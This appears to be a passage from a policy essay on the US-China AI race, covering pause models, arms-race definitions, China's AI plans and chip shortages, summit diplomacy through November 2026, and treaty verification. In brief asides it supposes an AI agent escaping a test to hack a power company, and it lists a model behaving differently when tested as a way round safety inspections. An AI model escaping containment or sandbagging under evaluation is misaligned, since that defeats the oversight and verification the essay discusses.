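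Companies can make the same argument about one another. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that "they" in "if we don't build it, they will" could mean China, but could also mean OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. A careful developer that expects all its competitors to build it anyway will never find a good time to stop.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's objection and presents a model that includes the situation that objection describes. The model extends the work of Armstrong and colleagues by allowing a catastrophe to be worse than losing the race. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is and how bad a catastrophe would be. Both states may pause,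 both may race, or each may pause only if it trusts the other. In the fourth case, called "Subversion", a careful leader pauses while the state behind it keeps racing.

Their formulas make it possible to estimate the effect of one state pausing alone. Suppose the winner gets everything, states are moderately uncertain about the technology, and the leader would have an 82 per cent chance of winning if both raced. If only the leader pauses, its chance of winning drops to about 68 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe also drops, from 15 per cent to about 5 per cent, because only a victory by the rival would then be dangerous.

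This changes if the rival is reckless enough, because a rival that takes bigger risks is more likely to win and more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. With the same lead, the leader's pause makes a catastrophe more likely overall only if the rival accepts a risk above about 43 per cent, almost three times the leader's own. The reply therefore holds only if the rival is far less careful than the leader. But these figures assume that a pause only slows the leader, which may still win. A leader that stopped work altogether while its rival continued would give up much more of its chance of winning. Two members of the team also work for the Future of Life Institute, so one would expect them to look for conditions under which a moratorium makes sense.

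The leading state can also reduce the danger without waiting for its rival to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* proposes sharing alignment methods, because no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. A government may therefore hesitate to share such a method.

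## Is there an AI arms race, and is China in it?

The danger of pausing alone depends partly on whether the rival is racing. China can invest heavily in AI without trying to be the first to build superintelligence, and two states can compete dangerously without being in an arms race as scholars define it. Politicians in Washington nonetheless usually assume that the United States and China are in an AI arms race.

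### What counts as an arms race

Political scientists use the term more narrowly than politicians do. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied a definition that Michael Wallace had proposed in 1979. It has three parts:

1. The states are roughly comparable in strength, and each makes its foreign and defence policy with the other closely in mind.
2. Their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time.
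3. The growth comes from their military rivalry and not from domestic causes.

Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. The standard examples of arms races are the naval contest between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear contest between the superpowers. Other scholars set different thresholds, but most also look for unusually rapid growth.

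Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons at CNAS, thought the United States and China were arguably comparable and interdependent enough to be in an arms race, but that they spent far too little on military AI for it to count as one. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Scharre also pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Private companies were investing much more in it than armed forces, but mostly in products unrelated to weapons.

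American spending plans have since grown. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. For 2027, it requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and the supply of forces under attack, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The two categories don't match exactly, so the real increase may be less than fourfold. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the whole defence request at $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than the year before, which is well above Wallace's threshold.

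Congress may not approve all of the requested money, however. The administration wants $350 billion of the total to come through reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reported that the reconciliation bill might not pass, although the Pentagon is relying on it to fund the start of its planned command for autonomous warfare. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* described the committee's recommendation as the largest in American history in real terms, but said it would bring defence spending to only 3.22 per cent of GDP, substantially below the Cold War average.

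China's military spending has not jumped in a comparable way. Free Malaysia Today's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026) reports that the defence budget rose by 7 per cent in 2026 and has grown by about 7 to 8 per cent a year since 2016. That is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold. A Stockholm research institute estimates that in 2024 the United States spent $997 billion on its military and China $314 billion. At most, then, only the United States is about to start spending as if it were in an arms race, and China is only one of its reasons. A general who presented the drone budget cited the fighting in Ukraine, and the Senate committee listed Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China.

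By Wallace's definition, there is still no AI arms race, but that definition doesn't measure how dangerous the contest is. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, a private data centre could matter more than every drone the Pentagon buys, and it would not appear in any defence budget. There is also no agreed way to judge who is ahead. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes that there are so many statistics on AI that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

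### Dangers that remain without an arms race

Scharre thought "security dilemma" described military AI better than "arms race" did. One result he worried about was that war could become too fast for people to control. Robert Work asked in 2016 what the United States would do if its competitors let machines make decisions and the machines decided faster, even if badly. Each side might hand more decisions to machines to keep up, and political leaders could then find it hard to limit or end a war.

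Stock markets have already had this problem. Automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices suddenly collapse, and regulators now require exchanges to halt trading when prices move too quickly. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on similar safeguards themselves.

The other danger is that armed forces will skip safety tests to get AI into service first. Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. This shows that haste is dangerous, but because the Osprey's managers were trying to meet a funding deadline rather than beat a foreign rival,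 it doesn't show how much haste international competition adds.

More direct evidence comes from Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Scharre had advised governments to avoid talking about an arms race for this reason. He wanted the United States to keep military AI but test its systems more thoroughly, say so publicly, and persuade other countries that untested systems could start a war nobody intended.

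### Inventing AI first or spreading it widely

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that AI's effect on the balance of power depends on how easily other countries can copy it. If armed forces can adapt commercial AI, many of them will soon have it, and whoever uses it first will not stay ahead for long. If the best military uses come from secret defence research, or if only the richest countries can afford the computing power, the leaders will keep a larger advantage. Both conditions now hold to some extent, since commercial companies lead the field but training the best models takes enormous data centres.

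Horowitz also thought that using a technology well mattered more than inventing it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first used its aircraft to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. His article covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, so it says little about a race to superintelligence. He left out general AI because experts in 2018 disagreed about whether it was decades or centuries away.

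Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, made a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than its rivals do, rather than by dominating the most innovative industry of its time, as many scholars had thought. Germany had the leading chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread more widely through the American economy.

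Ding attributes these successes largely to education that gives many people ordinary engineering skills, such as the night lectures at mechanics' institutes during Britain's industrial revolution and the computer science degrees that universities created in the computer age. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, and in *China's AI Implementation Gap* he cites China's slow adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and shortage of skilled workers. Microsoft's estimates for November 2025 support his view. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, they imply that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 per cent in China, although China had about 2.6 times as many users.

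*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains several scholars' discussions of Ding's book and his reply. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, and that the benefits take decades to arrive, longer than politicians plan for. Ding answers that researchers can measure how general a technology is, for instance by counting how many kinds of patent mention it. David Kang thinks China's size changes the comparison with Japan, because China has four times America's population and so needs only a quarter of America's income per person to match the size of its economy. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's economy is about 65 per cent as large as America's, while Japan's reached 71 per cent.

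Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a possibility that matters more for the case for primacy: AI may be unlike earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. In all Ding's historical cases, people had to learn the new technology before the economy could use it. If AI systems can do the engineers' work, the country that builds the best systems might also be the first to spread them. If they can't, American officials who concentrate on stopping leaks to China are neglecting the more important contest to spread AI through the economy. Ding thinks turning away Chinese students would be particularly harmful because they add to America's supply of AI engineers.

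Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, two American law professors, doubt that a lead in invention can last. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies can also learn from a rival through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

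Some technologies spread much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because these depend on factories and on skills that engineers learn by practice. AI depends on this kind of knowledge as well as on ideas that are easy to copy, so a Chinese laboratory can copy an American idea within months but still lack the chips to use it on the same scale.

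Arbel and Tokson's case is weaker if AI can improve itself. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let a follower catch up soon after automating its own research. But progress might speed up, as Aschenbrenner expects. They reply that a country could make its lead permanent only by disabling its rival, which would be a war of domination rather than the end of a race.

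### Telling civilian AI from military AI

Jervis's test is hard to apply to AI because states often cannot tell whether a system is military, let alone offensive. Horowitz points out that similar image-recognition software can tag holiday photographs or analyse video from military drones.

Brian Kot's Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), argues that the difficulty of telling civilian from military uses depends on the country as well as the technology. Kot considers how far private companies must serve the state, since a government with more control over companies can more easily divert their technology to the army. Kot also considers how closely the civilian and military industries work together, since the more they share, the more likely a civilian invention is to have a military use. A foreign government that cannot tell civilian from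 military uses has to prepare for the military ones.

From the 1990s, the United States generally let China buy technology for civilian purposes but refused sales that would directly and significantly help its military. The policy worked only if officials could tell who would use a product and what for. Under Xi Jinping, China has promoted military-civil fusion, a policy of getting the civilian and military sectors to share technology and resources. American officials lost confidence that they could separate civilian from military uses, which helps explain why they moved from blocking particular buyers to restricting sales of advanced chips to the whole country, as they did in October 2022.

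An article in the Cairo Review disputes this reasoning, arguing that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the army, and that Washington largely misunderstands military-civil fusion. This is a fair objection to treating every Chinese laboratory as part of the army. It doesn't remove the problem Kot describes, because a company without military customers may later have to accept them.

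Kot studied only one country, and he warns against drawing too simple a contrast between American free markets and Chinese state capitalism. Chinese officials could ask his two questions about the United States, and they would find technology companies with large Pentagon contracts and a government that tells Nvidia what it may sell. Kot calls his theory an extension of defensive realism, and it still applies if the two countries trade places, because each can believe that its own companies are ordinary businesses and that the other's are working for the state.

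### China's plans, companies and models

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. Its 2025 AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* links the initiative to a shortage of resources in the coming decades, which makes higher productivity urgent. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan finds ambitious targets for adoption and a long list of uses, from medical diagnosis to companionship. The plan's sections on computing power and data largely repeat existing policy.

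China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI only as something for which the country will "explore development paths". The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, so the plan may be referring to something less dramatic than Aschenbrenner has in mind. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

Published plans are limited evidence because a government seeking a decisive advantage might not say so. Its use of computing power is harder to hide. According to Transformer, China has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, as a large state-led AGI project would require. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but the American government has not combined its companies' data centres either. The American race to AGI is among companies, and Chinese companies could be in a similar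 race without a state project.

Transformer reports that the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want to build AGI. Alibaba's Eddie Wu has also talked about superintelligence since the autumn of 2025. But Transformer describes the companies' investment as a fraction of what Western laboratories spend, comparing the about $2 billion that Zhipu raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI. Alibaba would be a fairer comparison because Zhipu is a small company, though Transformer also cites an analyst who says American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

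Chinese researchers also disagree more about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs an institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that a truly general system must be able to act in the physical world, for instance through a robot, and doubt that language alone is enough. That explains why some Chinese scientists care less about building the largest possible language model, but they still aim to reach AGI by another route.

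China's models are also strong. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer calls 2025 the year China emerged as a frontier AI power. Leading Silicon Valley companies were using Alibaba's Qwen, and Moonshot's Kimi could compete with the best American models on some tests. Chinese developers have released many of these models openly, so anyone can download and run them. This wins users but also gives away the secrets that would matter most in a race for lasting dominance.

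That openness may not last. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw signs of a possible shift away from open models. But the draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that it wanted to prevent misuse. The proposal shows that Beijing considers some AI too valuable or too dangerous to export freely, as Washington concluded about chips in 2022. A government can reach that conclusion without planning to build superintelligence.

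### A dangerous fiction?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes only the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence. His argument is compatible with China caring about AI and competing fiercely over chips, exports and military systems. He calls the claim dangerous because it could be self-fulfilling.

The strongest evidence for his view is the gap between what Americans say about Chinese policy and what Chinese policymakers publish. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. The AI+ Initiative fits that description well, whereas a party seeking a decisive strategic advantage would need quite different priorities.

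Critics can point to Chinese companies, especially Wu's plan for Alibaba. Wu sells cloud computing, so he has a commercial reason to predict enormous demand for it. Alibaba's planned investment is stronger evidence than his predictions. It shows that at least one Chinese company is preparing for much more powerful AI, but not that the state has adopted the same goal.

Aschenbrenner would object that he predicted the Communist Party would come to take AGI seriously, so evidence that it had not done so by 2025 does not refute him. Offensive realists would add that a rival's present intentions are a poor guide to its future ones. These are reasonable grounds for watching China closely, but they do not support the claim that China is already racing. Advocates of primacy rely on that claim when they say that the United States has no choice.

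Ó hÉigeartaigh made his argument in 2025, and Wu's announcement, the new Five-Year Plan and the draft export controls have since made it easier to test. None of these shows a state-led race to superintelligence, but together they make "fiction" too strong a word for the idea that Chinese companies are racing. The word still fits the public evidence about the Chinese government fairly well.

### Lack of interest or lack of chips?

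If China is not racing, the reason may be that it prefers to spread AI widely, or that it cannot get enough chips to race. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, the US-China commission that had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, describes which reason applies as "an open question". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, gave Transformer an answer that combines the two. Ng said that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money, so they would be unwise to bet everything on larger models, and that the country's industry, specialized data and mid-level engineers suit a strategy of using AI widely.

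The shortage is severe. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published on 6 November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The estimate covers only two sites, so it doesn't show how much computing power China could assemble by linking several data centres.

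China's low computing power is almost no help in determining whether its government is pursuing superintelligence, although people on both sides of the argument cite it. China would have small data centres if its government wanted superintelligence but lacked chips, and also if it had never tried to build large ones. How China uses the chips it has is more informative.

| What to observe | If China prefers wide use | If China wants superintelligence but lacks chips |
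|---|---|---|
| **Total computing power** | Low compared with the United States | Low compared with the United States |
| **Who gets scarce chips** | Many companies and public services | A few laboratories training the largest models |
| **Response when good foreign chips go on sale** | Buys for ordinary uses, or refuses so as to protect Chinese chipmakers | Buys as many as it can and uses them for training |
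| **Release of the best models** | Mostly open | Increasingly secret |
| **Use of extra Chinese chips** | More services for users | Much larger training runs |

Suppose an analyst thinks China is equally likely to want superintelligence or to prefer wide use of AI. The analyst also thinks a government that wanted superintelligence but lacked chips would have a 60 per cent chance of visibly pooling them by now, while one that preferred wide use would have a 5 per cent chance. Seeing no pooling then lowers the probability that China wants superintelligence from 50 per cent to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.95), or about 30 per cent. The starting figures are only illustrative, but the calculation shows why the absence of pooling is useful evidence, though far from conclusive.

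China's rejection of Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025 is also evidence that it prefers not to race. A government that thought a few months could decide the future of the world would probably have taken the chips, even if it felt insulted by the American commerce secretary. But the H20 was more useful for running models than for training them. Officials may also have been competing over a longer period, and willing to fall behind for a few years to build up Huawei.

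The H200, which Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China, makes a better test because it is well suited to training. If Chinese officials directed a large supply of H200s, or equally good Huawei chips, to one or two laboratories for much larger training runs, that would be strong evidence that a shortage of chips had been holding China back. If they instead used most of them to run AI services for factories, hospitals and consumers, the preference for wide use would look genuine.

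The two explanations support different policies. If only a shortage of chips keeps China out of a race to superintelligence, loosening the American controls could bring it in. If China has other priorities, the controls are not needed to keep it out, and they give its leaders a reason to reconsider those priorities.

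## Can rivals agree? The record of summits and bilateral talks

Washington and Beijing could also try to settle their AI rivalry by agreement. Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful", while Kissinger and Allison expected the two governments to find shared interests if they talked privately. Since November 2023, the United States and China have endorsed several texts on AI, some with each other and some with dozens of other countries, but neither has accepted a limit on how powerful a system it may build.

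### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China despite objections within his party, and Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States. China and the United States joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned the difficulty of aligning them with human intent. The signatories presented AI as a shared danger and left out military uses and the rivalry over chips. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of mostly allied governments that did not include China. They backed government testing of new models before release, which was the summit's most practical result.

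South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union, all American partners, issued a leaders' declaration. A larger group of ministers agreed to work on defining severe risks, such as a model that evades human oversight or helps someone make a biological weapon. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. However, the Chinese company Zhipu AI was one of 16 developers that voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below a threshold of their own choosing.

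The positions reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, when about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and the United States and Britain refused. The statement covered access, jobs and energy use. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit was about who would lead in AI. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, objected to heavy European regulation, and warned other governments against relying on technology from authoritarian states.

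India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed its declaration, which focused on spreading the benefits of AI, especially to developing countries. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told delegates that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government could still endorse the declaration because it was voluntary.

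### China's plan and the rules for weapons

In July 2025, three days after Trump published his AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. The plan has 13 points, including help for developing countries, support for open-source software, a leading role for the United Nations, and systems for testing risks and sharing information about threats. It sets no limit on what Chinese laboratories or armed forces can build.

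A realist would point out that the host of an international organization gains influence over its agenda, and that free software and training win support from states that American export controls exclude. A state can seek these advantages and still have a real interest in safety. The United States had similar mixed motives when it built institutions after 1945, and other countries still found many of those institutions useful.

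A separate series of summits on military AI began in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the next meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a statement of principles, and neither the United States nor China signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

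The United Nations moved a little further on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so either country could have blocked the decision.

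The Geneva negotiators start from the laws of war, which apply equally to strong and weak armies, rather than from the balance of power. That makes it easier for many countries to take part, but they still disagree over what to prohibit. China has said it would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines as ones that nobody can switch off once launched and that cannot distinguish between targets, among other features. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the definition would leave China free to build most of the systems that worry other countries.

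### Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, a key architect of the chip controls, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side. The two sides issued no joint statement, and each had brought a different problem to discuss. The White House said the Americans had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said its diplomats had protested against American restrictions.

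Six months later, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that human beings should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese accounts both included this point, along with a promise to develop military AI prudently. The NSCAI had recommended the nuclear pledge in 2021, and the United States, Britain and France had made one in 2022. China agreed to it for the first time in Lima, while refusing wider talks on nuclear arms.

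The pledge required little of either government because neither is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles. Neither can check the other's command system, and the leaders said nothing about AI in early warning. The pledge may still help officials in either government who oppose automating some part of nuclear command, because they can now cite their president's word.

### The "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

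Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first summit, in Beijing, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date, and the United States issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor still considered the start of institution-building between the governments one of the summit's most important results.

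The first conversation took place in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it as part of their regular trade talks. National security officials and diplomats had handled the 2024 talks. Including AI in the trade talks gave it senior attention and regular meetings, but also put it alongside tariffs, where either side could use it as a bargaining chip.

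After the Washington summit of 23 to 25 September, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status of the talks** | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their "establishment" |
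| **Subject** | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Communication channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence," so the White House was not announcing talks specifically about systems far more capable than people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The two texts differ only slightly on dates, though the American wording would have allowed an earlier meeting.

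The two governments also framed the visit differently. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh of eight items, between drug enforcement and two giant pandas for Atlanta. The first is a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi applies "strategic stability", an arms controllers' term, much more broadly, to the whole relationship, including trade. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios, on the American side, welcomed dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance".

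Some people likened the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and might assume that the U.S. government had ordered it. A quick warning could persuade them otherwise, especially if it came before they discovered the break-in.

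Bessent told CNBC that he wanted to cover AI agents that run out of control as well as hackers and other non-state actors, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. But the White House did not define what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what each side would have to report. In 1971, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized event that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. A government that reports an AI incident may reveal what its companies' systems can do, so it has a reason to wait unless the rules are clear.

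A channel also works only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. The September summit dealt with that problem separately, with the two armed forces agreeing to complete a memorandum on crisis communication. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

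### What happened in November 2026

Both sides had plans for the next exchange. In October, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that Chinese negotiators expected to discuss specific problems in November because they had run short of time in September. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026) suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a side fails to report. On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

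Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The article does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, rules for the incident channel or an agreement on military AI.

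Bessent gave a fuller account on television the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond the Lima pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent did not say what makes an action major or what a human has to do. Launching a thousand drones that choose their own targets would arguably count as human involvement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement, but its phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in the Chinese account.

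It is therefore uncertain whether the promised exchange took place. The leaders discussed AI in the month promised for the exchange, and American officials may count that conversation as the exchange. But neither government is known to have announced a separate session, a list of reportable incidents or an exchange of testing methods. A commentary by Gilad Abiri, the law professor who coined "Regulation Sacrifice", still described the dialogue on 24 November as scheduled for that month. Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

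Competition over chips continued throughout. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent remotely. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described warm gestures between the leaders alongside unresolved disputes over these controls. Bessent saw no conflict between the military understanding and American efforts to stay ahead. He said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. If that continues, Washington will have less to offer in exchange for restraint and less control over the hardware that any inspection would depend on.

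### What inspectors could check

In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. An agreement on AI would face the same difficulty, since outsiders can observe only some of what matters.

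| What an agreement might limit | How others could check | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced chips** | Records from the few factories that make them, and inspections of stocks | Smuggling, or a secret factory |
| **Large data centres** | Satellite images, electricity use and heat | Many small sites linked together |
| **Large training runs** | Logs from chips, or monitoring devices attached to them | Undeclared chips, or false records |
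| **Safety tests** | Inspectors run the tests themselves | A model that behaves differently when tested |
| **Algorithms** | Interviews, whistleblowers and spies | An idea can fit in an email |
| **Intentions** | No direct check | Leaders can lie or change their minds |

The largest training runs are hard to hide. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report runs that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. With servers and cooling, the chips would draw around 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

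Inspectors also need to know what a data centre's chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method that works roughly as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, detailed enough for someone to repeat parts of it.
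3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and ask the developer to show which training run produced each fingerprint.
4. They repeat a short part of the run and check that the result matches.
5. Other inspectors track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

The random sample of chips can be small. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and its owner secretly uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 100 chips at random, the probability that they find at least one of these is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If the owner uses only 1,000 chips for the run, the probability is about 63 per cent, and further inspections would raise it.

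Sampling cannot find chips at a site that inspectors do not know about. If a country has a million H100s and inspectors can account for 98 per cent of them, the missing 20,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than five months. The count would therefore have to be very accurate and include chips that companies sold or smuggled before the agreement began.

The limit would also go out of date. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a training run that took 29,000 chips at first would take about 3,600 two years later. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary businesses and universities, or find a way to restrict research on better algorithms. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers, including Abecassis, published in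 2025 would do both. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of Biden's threshold, and put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in monitored facilities.

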